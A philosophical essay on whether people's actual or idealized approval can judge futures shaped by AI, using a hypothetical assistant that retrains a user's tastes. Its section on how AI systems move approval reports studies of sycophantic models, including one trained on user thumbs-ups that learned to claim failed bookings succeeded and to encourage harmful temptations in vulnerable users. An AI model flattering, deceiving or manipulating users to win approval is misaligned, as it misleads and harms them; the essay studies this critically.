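# Fully informed approval as a test of futures shaped by AI

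## Why people's approval may not show that a future is good

Informed approval is the attitude a person would have towards an outcome if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned without error. Moral philosophers have used the idea since the nineteenth century, mostly to explain what makes a life good for the person who lives it, and some writers on artificial intelligence have since considered it as a possible goal for very capable AI systems. The alternative is actual approval, the favourable attitude that people in fact have, or report, towards an outcome. Elections and satisfaction surveys rely on actual approval, which is usually adequate.

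People's approval becomes unreliable when the thing they are judging can change them. An AI system that for years chooses what someone reads and whom she meets may also change what she likes. Her approval of the result is then poor evidence that the result is good, because the same system produced both the result and her approval.

Suppose Ana has had an AI assistant for five years. It has arranged her work, her evenings and most of her social life, and it has trained her tastes along the way. She rates her life now at 9 out of 10. Five years ago, before the assistant had any influence on her, she would have rated this same life at 3, so the difference between the ratings comes from the change in her.

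Ana's 9 still matters, and anyone who wants to overrule it owes her an explanation. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, surveys the view that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. He traces part of its appeal to internalism about a person's good, the claim that nothing is good for someone unless it can connect with what she cares about. He writes that it is hard to believe people benefit from things that will never interest them. Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, finds that people also defer to others' preferences out of respect for persons and a reluctance to impose anything alien on them.

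### How approval goes wrong

The most obvious problem is that people may not know enough about what they are approving. In a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to drink from a glass because he thinks it holds water, when it holds bleach. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart because she does not know that they are incompatible. Ignorance can also keep people from wanting what would be good for them. In another of Sobel's examples, someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it, even though he would love it and eating it would do him good. This is a reason not to assume that Ana's earlier 3 is the accurate number, since five years ago she may not have known what she was missing.

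A defender of actual desires can answer cases like the bleach. Heathwood imagines longing for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has become allergic to cherries. He says that eating it is good for him in itself, because he wants it, but bad for him on the whole, because it frustrates so many of his other desires, such as the desire not to feel sick. This seems right about the pie, but the answer works only because he still has those other desires after he eats it.

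People's preferences often change to fit what they can get. Elster (2016) calls such preferences adaptive in *Sour grapes*, a chapter that dates from 1983. His example is the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. If satisfied wants were the measure of welfare, keeping the grapes from the fox would not make him worse off. Yet he dislikes them only because he is sure that he will never have them, so his dislike can hardly justify keeping them from him.

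Nussbaum describes talking with severely malnourished women in the desert outside Mahabubnagar, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Their village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme, the women apparently felt no anger about this and did not consider themselves malnourished. Afterwards they protested to the local government and asked for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They also washed more often and kept flies off their food, and Nussbaum says they would not choose to go back. Satisfaction surveys before and after the programme would presumably have shown a decline.

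Researchers disagree about how common such adaptation is. In *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Ingrid Robeyns reports Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education chose to do so. Robeyns also quotes David Clark, who finds only "limited support" for the adaptation argument in development studies, and cites Serene Khader's warning that outsiders can mistake a hard trade-off, or an unfamiliar way of flourishing, for a deformed preference. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* adds that adaptation covers several processes, with no single lesson for theories of wellbeing. So contentment in poor conditions is a reason to look closer, but it does not prove that the person's judgement is faulty.

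Both of these failures can happen without anyone intending them. Deliberate shaping is different because the system also influences the judgement of the people who evaluate its work. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick described a similar problem with a person's own conduct in *Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874). He wrote that one of the worst consequences of some conduct is that it changes people's desires until they want their lesser good more than their greater. A man might live until death as a "contented pig" and never regret it. Nussbaum makes a similar point about politics, arguing that tradition and intimidation can manipulate even people's preference for basic liberties.

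The preface to the reissue of Elster's *Sour Grapes* considers the extreme case, in which preferences adapt without limit. Whatever anyone does will then satisfy them, so the instruction to satisfy them gives no guidance. An assistant that was good enough at training tastes could have given Ana nearly any life and still received its 9. How close present AI systems come to this is an empirical question. Heathwood's answer about the pie doesn't help her either, because the assistant has trained her other desires too, and none of them conflicts with the life it gave her.

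Shaping what people want may not be wrong in itself. The programme in Andhra Pradesh set out to change what the women wanted, and Nussbaum records that critics accuse feminists who do this of brainwashing women. She thinks the critics are wrong, and on the facts she gives it is hard to disagree. Parents and piano teachers also train tastes on purpose. To explain what went wrong with Ana's approval, if anything did, we need to know how the assistant's influence differs from a piano teacher's, and the two ratings cannot show this.

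### From actual to informed approval

The usual fix is idealization, which means asking what a person would want if she knew more, vividly grasped what that knowledge amounts to, and reasoned correctly. Whatever she would favour under these conditions has her informed approval.

Sidgwick reached a version of this in steps, each answering a failure of the one before. He began with Thomas Hobbes's claim that a man calls good whatever he desires. But a man may want champagne that he knows will disagree with him, or a prize that disappoints him once he wins it, so Sidgwick concluded that what people desire at a given moment is only "apparent good". He also noticed that a prudent man curbs his desire for things he can't get, such as fine weather or great wealth, without judging them any less good, unlike the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Sidgwick therefore turned to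 what a person would desire if he thought he could get it and had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what having it would be like.

If a future is good whenever the people in it look back with approval, then a man who becomes a contented pig has a good future, because the pig regrets nothing. Sidgwick avoids this result by judging from the man's present standpoint. He defines a man's good on the whole as what he would desire *now* if he accurately foresaw, and could fully imagine, the consequences of every course open to him. The man would consider the pig's later satisfaction, but that satisfaction does not settle whether his future is good.

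Ana would have given her life a rating of 3 before the assistant influenced her, and she gives it a 9 now. Nobody knows what rating the earlier Ana or the present Ana would give with full information. Those two informed ratings might agree, but they might not, since full information might leave trained tastes as they are. A test of informed approval therefore needs a baseline self, the version of the person from which the idealization starts. Sidgwick picks one with the word "now" but gives little argument for the choice.

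He liked the fact that the definition involves no judgement of value, only facts about what someone would desire under certain conditions. Even so, he thought it closer to common sense to say that a person's good is what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason. This demands much more than adding facts, which leaves Ana's values to her, because harmony with reason might require overruling them. Heathwood reports a suspicion that some defenders of idealization blur this line. They hope that a fully informed person would lose all desire to torture kittens or to spend her life counting blades of grass, but it is hard to see why information alone must have that effect. If idealization removes the desires for things that are not good to get, it relies on some standard of good other than desire.

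### Defining the good and finding it out

People can appeal to informed approval in two ways. Some use it to define a person's good, in what is called a full-information account. On this view, a life's being good for Ana simply consists in her favouring it under full information. Others treat informed approval as evidence. They think Ana's good consists in something else, perhaps happiness, friendship or health, and that she judges it more reliably when she is well informed.

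According to Heathwood, economists came to treat a measure of welfare as welfare itself over the twentieth century. The early welfare economist A. C. Pigou held that welfare consists of states of consciousness, but he wanted something he could measure, so he used people's desires, expressed in money, as an indirect gauge. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and defined welfare as the satisfaction of preferences. An assistant that aims at Ana's rating likewise treats a measure as the goal, whether or not its makers intended it to.

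David Enoch has turned the distinction into an objection, which Sobel sets out in order to answer it. Someone who wants to know the time has reason to charge her watch's battery and clean its mechanism, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a better watch tracks it more closely. But if the watch's reading *made* it that time, any reading would be correct, and maintaining the watch would be pointless. Enoch thinks full-information accounts treat desires like this second watch. If Ana's desires make things good for her, he sees no reason to improve them first. If improving them does make sense, he argues, that must be because they track a good that was already there.

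Sobel replies with an analogy to tasting ice cream. To find out which flavour someone likes best, a careful tester has her cleanse her palate between samples and makes sure she is equally hungry for each. The tester does not need a prior right answer to aim at. The precautions ensure that the taster responds to each flavour as it really is, and her liking still settles the matter. Sobel argues that information likewise gives a person an accurate view of an option, and that the authority comes from her response to the option, seen accurately.

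This looks like a good answer to Enoch for ordinary choices, but it assumes that a person's tastes stay much the same throughout the tasting. Ana's assistant has spent five years shaping hers. "Cleansing" her palate might mean going back to her old tastes or giving the new ones a fair trial, and the ice cream test offers no way to choose between these.

As crazy88 and the co-author point out, a definition of what is good for a person must give a plausible and unambiguous answer in every case, while a method for learning about her good only has to be accurate enough for its purpose. Suppose that a fully informed Ana would endorse her present life, although her health is failing and she has lost every friend whom the assistant did not pick. Someone who uses her informed approval as evidence can weigh it against those facts and decide that it is probably mistaken. If her informed approval defines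 what is good for her, those facts cannot count against it, because her informed view already takes them into account.

Loeb (1995) thinks that full-information theories have lasted because of two intuitions about value. Roughly, a person's good should be something that can motivate her, and it should also be what she would choose if she knew more. He argues that no single theory can adequately account for both.

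### Advisors and observers

Several later accounts descend fairly directly from Sidgwick's. In 1971, John Rawls identified a person's good with the plan of life that person would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts, and Heathwood names Sidgwick as the inspiration. Richard Brandt, in 1979, proposed what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly confronts a desire with the facts to see whether it survives. John Harsanyi wrote in 1982 of the preferences someone would have if they had all the facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a suitable state of mind. In *Facts and values*, first published in 1986, Railton (2003) identified an individual's good with what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want his actual self to want. Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to machines in 2004 with coherent extrapolated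 volition, a proposal that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, where those wishes agree.

Railton's version introduces an ideal advisor, a fully informed and fully rational version of a person who says what she wants her actual self to want. An example used by crazy88 and the co-author shows why the advisor is needed. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her has no desire to do so because she already knows every starting time. She would still want her actual self to check the listings, so her advice is useful even though her desires for herself are not.

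The ideal advisor is easily confused with the ideal observer, which most philosophers associate with a 1952 article by Roderick Firth. *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (Kawall, 2006) explains that, in the standard form of the theory, an action is morally right if and only if an ideal observer would approve of it. Firth's observer is an omniscient, impartial figure rather than any particular person, and she has no special concern for Ana. Ana's ideal advisor is an improved version of Ana who judges what would be good for Ana.

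A person's advisor and an impartial observer can disagree about the same facts. If the assistant gave Ana a very good life by steering her away from a brother who needed her, her advisor might be content with this, while an impartial observer might condemn it. Brandt belongs to both traditions, since he supported an ideal observer theory early in his career.

### Where the positions part

The main positions are actual approval, Brandt's psychotherapy, Railton's advisor and Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, and their defenders disagree over four questions.

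One objection is that it is unclear why Ana should defer to a fully informed version of herself, since she is not that person. Norlin (1995), reviewing the philosopher Connie Rosati, reports her argument that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. This requirement, called internalism, was meant to rule out alienation, in which Ana can recognize no reason to accept a verdict about her own good. Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts that idealized attitudes can serve as a privileged standard without strong empirical assumptions. He thinks that people can choose how much weight to give the views of various hypothetical selves.

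Full information may not yield a single answer. Ana's outlook changes over time, so there is a fully informed Ana for each year of her life. crazy88 and the co-author describe Sobel's objection that these selves may give conflicting advice. The term "indeterminacy" covers both this situation and the worse one in which no coherent idealized Ana exists.

The test may also fail to protect against manipulation, which was the reason for replacing actual approval with informed approval. Someone has to select and order the relevant facts, and if Ana's assistant does it, the assistant may manipulate her informed approval too. Starting from Ana as she was five years ago keeps the assistant's influence out of the baseline, but it also discards whatever she has really learned since.

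The last problem is that no one will ever meet the fully informed Ana, so somebody must predict her verdict, and the prediction may be inaccurate. Kawall, defending ideal observers against a similar worry, says that prediction does not require sharing a point of view, since people can work out how a bat will react without having echolocation themselves. But people can correct their guesses about a bat by watching what it does next, which they can't do with the fully informed Ana.

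## Keeping actual approval as the test

Nobody can interview the fully informed Ana, so anyone who relies on her verdict has to trust whoever reports it. The present Ana can speak for herself. If a survey firm records her 9 as a 6, she can complain, and if a newspaper claims that people like her are miserable, she can write in to disagree. But if an official announces that she would hate her life if she understood it properly, he can dismiss any protest from her as ignorance. Colonial governors and husbands have claimed to know what other people would want if they knew better.

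This is probably the best argument for keeping actual approval as the test. It allows that people are often wrong about their own lives, and assumes only that it is much harder to attribute invented views to a real person than to an idealized one. Heathwood (2005), in *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, mentions two further attractions of tying a person's good to her desires. Liberals like the idea because it leaves people free to pursue their own conception of a good life. Economists like it because choices seem to reveal preferences, although Heathwood is less optimistic about measuring welfare this way.

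### Mistaken desires without idealization

If people's actual desires determine what is good for them, it is hard to explain how they can want things that harm them. Mark Murphy, in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (1999), argued that desire theorists can explain this without replacing people's actual desires with better informed ones. Heathwood has defended the same conclusion at length.

Their answer starts from intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. Heathwood gives the example of switching on a CD player to hear the Pixies. If the machine lights up but no music comes out, the listener has gained nothing, because he wanted the machine on only for the music. Similarly, the man with the glass of bleach wants its contents only to relieve his thirst. Drinking the bleach doesn't give him what he wanted, so a defender of actual desires need not say that it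 did him any good.

Some harmful desires are intrinsic, though. Heathwood describes a patient who dreads the drill and wants to stay away from the dentist, although he knows that going is in his long-term interest. More information would not help him. Heathwood gives the same answer as for the cherry pie, but defines the terms exactly. An outcome is *intrinsically* good for someone if, of two lives exactly alike except for that outcome, the life that contains it is better. It is good for him *all things considered* if the life he would lead with it is better than the life he would lead without it. Avoiding the drill is intrinsically good for the patient, but it brings toothache and keeps him from eating the foods he likes, so all things considered he should go.

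The simplest version of the theory calculates a person's welfare by adding the intensity of each intrinsic desire she fulfils and subtracting the intensity of each one that goes unfulfilled. Heathwood adds that she must still want the thing when she gets it, a condition he calls concurrence. Suppose a man has always wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party, but a week beforehand his tastes change to easy listening. Playing him rock and roll would do him no good, however long he used to want it. Concurrence also helps with Sobel's pineapple case. If the man who has never tasted pineapple starts to want it at the first bite, from that point on he is getting something he wants.

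Ana does well on this theory. Her rating of 3 expresses desires that she no longer has, so it doesn't count. Heathwood discusses a similar case, in which late-night infomercials persuade an insomniac to want a Flowbee, a haircutting device that works with a vacuum cleaner. If the man no longer wants it when it arrives, it does him no good, and if he can't afford it, buying it was bad for him overall. But if he is pleased with it and stays pleased, Heathwood concludes that he is better off. In his view, a desire is not defective merely because we object to how it arose. Some would complain that the man doesn't *really* want the Flowbee, but Heathwood can make sense of this only as a claim that the desire conflicts with many of the man's other desires. Ana's assistant has left her with few conflicting desires.

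Some invented numbers show how large this concession is. Suppose five years ago Ana wanted to play the cello well, with an intensity of 8, but was making no progress. She also wanted to see her old friends every week, with an intensity of 6, and did. Her total was 6 − 8 = −2. The assistant has since replaced both desires with desires for a nightly quiz (6) and for the dramas it picks for her (5), and she gets both, for a total of 11. By this count, losing interest in the cello and her friends has made her 13 points better off. It is often easier to change what someone wants than to provide it, so a system designed to maximize the total would have good reason to do this to nearly everyone.

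Heathwood gives a partial answer when he discusses people who prefer Muzak to Mozart. He says they tend to get bored and never want Muzak as intensely as others want Mozart, so they benefit less from their tastes in the long run. This is plausible for Muzak, but the same reasoning applies to Ana only if her assistant is bad at its job, because a good one would keep her keen on the quiz.

In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, Heathwood (2006) prefers a version of the theory on which a person benefits when she *believes* she is getting what she wants. He adopts it to handle an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which someone meets a gravely ill stranger on a train, hopes that he recovers and never hears of him again. It would be odd if the stranger's recovery improved the life of a person who never learns of it. A difficulty with this version is that an assistant could also benefit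 Ana by lying to her, as long as she never found out.

Heathwood rejects the obvious repair, which is to idealize Ana's desires. He calls ideal desires the "deus ex machina" of this literature. He points out that irrational desires can survive full information, and he denies that a person necessarily benefits from getting something that only her idealized self wants. This second objection is close to Enoch's question of why anyone should idealize at all. Heathwood grants that a terrorist who delights in the suffering of children may be very well off, and thinks this is part of why we find the case outrageous. But on his account, theories of welfare leave open whether a situation in which everyone is well off is a good one, and he measures virtue, dignity and achievement on separate scales. So even if Ana's 9 is an accurate report of how well her life is going for her, we need a further argument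 to show that a future full of people like her would be good.

### Satisfaction that is informed and autonomous

The philosopher L. W. Sumner tries to keep the person's own verdict while excluding verdicts that rest on deception or manipulation. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure* (1992), he asks what is worth saving in the old view that a life goes well when the person living it finds it agreeable or satisfying. He notes that Jeremy Bentham and his utilitarian followers treated pleasures as purely mental states that people can identify by introspection and that involve nothing in the outside world. But even careful introspection can fail to reveal that a person has been deceived.

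In his book *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), Sumner therefore requires that happiness be authentic. A person's satisfaction with her life determines how well it is going for her, provided she is informed about it and her judgement is autonomous, meaning that it is her own. The demand for information is modest, because a fact matters only if learning it would change how she feels about her life. In one of his examples, a woman has been happy for years with a partner who, unknown to her, is unfaithful and is using her. Sumner leaves it to her to decide, when she finds out, whether her happiness was a sham or those years were good anyway. Autonomy requires that her standards did not come from indoctrination or a similar process that undermined her ability to reflect on them. He presumes that people's reports are authentic until there is evidence against them.

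Whether Ana passes depends on what the assistant did. Suppose it made suggestions and told her what it was doing, and she sometimes turned it down. That is roughly what a piano teacher does, and her 9 would pass. Now suppose it tested thousands of small variations on her evenings, dropped whatever led her to question it, and never told her. She might still meet the condition on information, because someone could explain the whole five years to her and she might repeat her 9. But she would be judging that explanation by standards the assistant had also trained, so she would fail the condition on autonomy.

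This seems right, and it partly explains how the assistant differs from the piano teacher, which Heathwood's theory does not. But when Ana fails Sumner's conditions, her 9 loses its authority without her old 3 gaining any, and the conditions don't provide another rating to use instead. Someone choosing between two futures in which everybody fails the conditions couldn't use people's ratings to tell which is better.

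Someone also has to decide whether Ana's capacity for reflection is intact. She can't settle this by insisting that it is, so she is partly back in the position of the woman the official calls ignorant. Sumner's presumption in favour of people's reports keeps this problem small as long as manipulation is rare. If most people lived with assistants like Ana's, there would be evidence against their reports too.

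### How far AI systems move approval

The best measurements so far concern single conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale before and after discussing it by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. A conversation with a debater moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and a conversation with an AI system moved them another 4.6 points. Of the people who began by opposing the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the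 group of persuaders.

A large shift in approval is weak evidence that someone has become better informed. A defender of actual approval might reply that these people had simply learned something, and the AI systems did convey a lot of information. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. But false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had made things up. However, the participants were paid volunteers discussing public policy with strangers, and people may hold more firmly to opinions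 about their own lives.

Approval was not the target for any of these AI systems, but it becomes the target when developers train models on users' ratings. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In an explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some testers had found the model slightly "off" before the release. But users in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups, rated it well, and according to *The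 User Is Always… a Genius!* this persuaded OpenAI to launch it.

Both sides can cite this episode. Users' ratings helped to produce a model that flattered them and then helped to get it released, which seems to count against actual approval as the test. But users also complained, and the company acted within days, without asking what idealized versions of them would approve. The ratings and the complaints reflected different kinds of approval. In a passage reproduced in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. People may like a flattering reply and still dislike being flattered all week. It also helped that the flattery was crude and public. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and they could compare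 notes. Ana cannot do that, because nobody else has her assistant.

An experiment with simulated users suggests that training on approval can lead to flattery that is much harder to spot. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, to earn thumbs-ups from users played by other language models. In one setting, the model had to book travel with a tool that failed, and users tended to mark it down if it admitted the error. It learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, it acted as a therapist to people tempted by drugs, theft or violence. Even when only 2% of them would reward encouragement to act on the temptation, it learned to encourage those few while giving everyone else proper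 advice. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

The researchers had designed these users to reward bad behaviour and put hints of gullibility in the vulnerable users' backgrounds for the model to pick up. The experiment shows what training on approval can produce if some people approve of what harms them, but it does not show how many real people do.

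Two studies of real users suggest that some do. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had participants discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI system that was either sycophantic or not. Those who got the sycophantic one were more convinced that they were in the right, by about 1.06 points on the rating scale, and less willing to repair the relationship, by about 0.51. They also rated its responses 0.38 points higher and were more likely to want to use it again, by 0.51. Some of them may have been in the right, but random assignment would have spread such people across both groups, so at least part of the extra conviction came from the flattery.

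In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in ordinary use of Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of them worked. Another language model classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, flagging those that could leave a user with false beliefs and those in which the user handed moral judgements or personal decisions over to the AI. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

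The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumb up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. Among conversations with signs that the harm had already happened, ratings were again above average when users had taken on false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that the AI had written for them.

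That last result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers often identified such cases by people's regret. People also chose whether to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Still, people are unlikely to give a conversation a low rating because of harm they haven't noticed, and the results for false beliefs suggest the same.

### Protecting the process

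A defender of actual approval can accept all of this evidence. When someone rigs an election, the usual remedy is to hold it again under fair conditions, not to have an expert work out how wiser voters would have voted. Similarly, the defender can make sure that Ana can leave the assistant, give her other sources of advice, and ask her after some time whether she regrets anything. The defender can then treat her own answer as the verdict.

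The evidence that waiting helps is fairly good. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 participants five to ten months later. The effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human had fallen from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. A poll at that point would have produced answers mostly free of the original conversation's influence. But participants usually had only one conversation per topic, and the researchers say future work must test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. Ana talks to her assistant every day, so waiting will not help her unless the conversations stop.

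Delay also has to come before the decision. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a professional fundraiser. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate, but the charity already had the first gifts. This does no harm when the stake is a pound, but it can when people are selling a house or signing a constitution.

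A right to cancel would protect Ana from the assistant's daily influence only if she might want to use it. The sycophantic system in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues made people keener to come back, and Sharma and colleagues describe users who were distressed by message limits and said they couldn't get through the day without the AI. The defender could go further and require Ana to spend three months without the assistant before anyone asks for her rating. Suppose she then gives her life a 4. We couldn't tell from that rating alone whether the assistant had been inflating her earlier 9 or whether she misses something good, as people do when they lose their glasses.

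Rival sources of advice work best when they make different mistakes. A second assistant from another company might tell Ana what the first one leaves out, but if both companies train on users' ratings, both assistants may flatter her. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the companies that build the most persuasive systems could give one side of a debate an advantage by choosing which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the models. An old friend might do better than a second assistant, if Ana still has a friend her first assistant didn't choose.

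Asking people later whether they regret a choice identifies some mistakes. Users who sent the AI's messages to partners and relatives often regretted it immediately, and a typical comment was "it wasn't me". But most of the users who came to believe conspiracy theories or other falsehoods expressed no regret, even after some of them had lost money or ended relationships because of those beliefs.

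These safeguards would probably catch a good deal of manipulation, particularly when it is brief or its effects are painful, and they would be worth having under any other test too. But they don't cover contentment that no manipulator produced. The women whom Nussbaum met near Mahabubnagar had plenty of time to reconsider, and there was no persuasive machine for them to leave. Their view changed because a programme told them about nutrition and clean water. The defender can call the programme a rival source of advice, but then he has to decide which facts people ought to hear before their approval counts, which is close to requiring informed approval.

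He also needs a person who can get away from the influence and then assess it. Ana at least had tastes of her own before the assistant arrived. A child who grows up with an assistant has no earlier self to compare with, and three months without it won't give her one.

The most serious gap appears when people must choose between whole futures, because they have to choose before anyone lives in the result. They can ask whether the public now approves of a description of a future, but the public has never lived there and may misunderstand the description. Or they can try to predict whether the future's inhabitants will approve of it, but those inhabitants will have grown up under its influences. Delay, exit, rival advice and regret can improve the approval of people who already exist, but none of these is available to people who don't exist yet.

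## Brandt's test: desires that remain after confronting the facts

A test of informed approval has to specify which facts people must hear before their approval counts, and how they should take them in. Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, set out a procedure for this in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He wanted to criticize desires using only facts and logic. On his view, a critic who calls a desire mistaken has to show that it would weaken or disappear if the facts influenced it as much as they could, and can't just call its object vulgar or unworthy.

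Brandt called the procedure cognitive psychotherapy, a misleading name because it needs no therapist. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the procedure keeps only the part of clinical therapy that confronts people with facts and logic.

### The procedure

The procedure applies to intrinsic desires. Ana's desire for her nightly quiz counts as one if it would remain when she put the quiz's likely consequences out of her mind. Facts can change other desires, as when the man with the glass learns that it holds bleach. Intrinsic desires are harder to change, and Sennett suggests that this may be why Brandt concentrates on them.

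The person starts from the available information, which for Brandt means whatever the science of her day accepts, anything else that publicly accessible evidence supports, and the principles of logic. Murphy notes that Brandt requires only "established facts", whereas Sidgwick and Railton require perfect or full information. So a desire can pass the test at one time and fail it at another. A taste for cigarettes might have passed in 1900, before anyone had established that smoking causes lung cancer, but might fail today.

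In Brandt's test, only relevant information counts. He defines a fact as relevant to a desire if having it in mind would change how much the person wants the thing.

She then represents the relevant facts to herself repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Knowing them is not enough, since plenty of smokers know the mortality figures and still smoke. A smoker would have to picture the cancer ward in detail, again and again, and presumably at moments when he wants a cigarette, because thinking about it only at other times is unlikely to affect the craving.

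Other people may supply facts, but they may not use their prestige, evaluative language, outside rewards and punishments, or artificially induced states such as relaxation. A doctor may tell a smoker what tar does to the lungs, but she may not call smoking disgusting, pay him to stop, or hypnotize him. Brandt worries that any of these could bring someone else's values into the result.

A desire that would not survive this treatment is irrational. Every other desire is rational, including any new one that the treatment would create. Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, gives the example of wanting children, which is irrational if the desire would not survive repeated, vivid thoughts of dirty diapers, sleepless nights and endless squabbles, though he supposes there are also points in favor of having children. By "rational", Brandt means only that it is not irrational to have the desire, and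 someone who lacks it makes no mistake.

Brandt also uses the test to assess actions. As Hubin explains, an action is rational "to a first approximation" if the person would perform it with the desires she has and the best beliefs she could have. It is fully rational only if she would perform it when all her desires were rational too. Brandt proposes that philosophers replace talk of what is good with talk of what is "rationally desired". He offers this as a reform of moral language and does not claim that it is what people already mean.

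Rosati (1995) groups Brandt's theory with Railton's under the label "Ideal Advisor", but nobody gives advice in Brandt's procedure. It concerns the desires Ana herself would still have at the end.

### Why some desires should fade

Brandt bases his confidence that facts can change intrinsic desires on the psychology of conditioning. People come to like a neutral thing for itself when it regularly accompanies something pleasant, and the liking spreads to similar things. Hubin imagines someone who has so often enjoyed a cool drink after turning on a tap that she now wants to turn on taps for no further reason.

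In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, Piper (2008) describes three ways to undo such learning. In counterconditioning, something unpleasant replaces the pleasant accompaniment. In inhibition, the person encounters the thing without the pleasant accompaniment until it no longer attracts her. In discrimination, she focuses on how the thing differs from whatever she associates with it. Discrimination matters most to Brandt, presumably because people can do it just by thinking. In one of Piper's examples, an infant gets condensed milk together with affection and grows into an adult who craves condensed milk and neglects her friends. Reminding herself that milk and affection are different should weaken the craving.

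Brandt describes four common kinds of mistaken desire. Some desires depend on false beliefs. Piper imagines someone who wants to become a stockbroker because he thinks his parents want him to be financially secure for life, but then learns that they care more about his happiness. Other desires and aversions come from advertising or culture rather than experience of the thing itself, so people may shun a low-prestige job that they would find quite satisfying. A third kind comes from generalizing from untypical cases, as when someone once bitten by a dog expects every dog to bite. Finally, severe deprivation early in life can produce outsized desires, such as a drive to accumulate wealth after a poor childhood or a drive for recognition after a neglected one.

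Piper doubts that desires caused by deprivation would fade. A rich man who thinks back on his early poverty may congratulate himself and want his wealth even more, or the desire may be so deeply part of his character that nothing removes it.

The clinical evidence does little to settle this. Sennett points out that many of the therapies Brandt draws on combine facts with relaxation or hypnosis, and the facts may work only in that combination. Brandt removed the relaxation but kept the vividness and repetition, which are not purely matters of fact and logic either. Norman Daniels, whom Sennett quotes, adds that the learning theory behind the account may be only a fragment of an adequate one. Brandt anticipated such complaints and replied early in the book that even if his psychology needed revision, he would have shown how psychology can bear on ethics, and others could do the same with better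 theories. This reply is reasonable, but until someone does that work, claims about which desires would survive are mostly educated guesses.

### A job offer and a nightly quiz

Suppose a Harvard professor is offered a job in Los Angeles and is reluctant to take it. His reluctance comes from one bad week there in a hotel by the airport and from the jokes of colleagues who have never lived in the city. Under Brandt's procedure, he would picture an ordinary week in the new job, with its actual commute, students and February weather. He would do this several times, including when he caught himself drafting a refusal. He would also remind himself how little a week by the airport resembles living in the city.

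If the reluctance fades, it was irrational, because it came from an untypical case and from other people's attitudes. If he still wants to stay, perhaps because he loves the snow, his reluctance is rational and he can turn the offer down. He reaches either result without being told that sunshine is better than snow. The procedure works well here because he can easily get the facts and his dislike of the city has an identifiable source.

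Ana's tastes give a more mixed result. She no longer wants to see her old friends every week. If the assistant caused this by reminding her, often and accurately, of the evenings that went badly, it would be a deliberate version of the dog bite. If she vividly recalled the other evenings too, her old wish might well return, and Brandt would count it as rational because the procedure had created it. So his test can find a mistake in what the assistant did to Ana, which Heathwood's theory could not, without treating her earlier 3 as correct.

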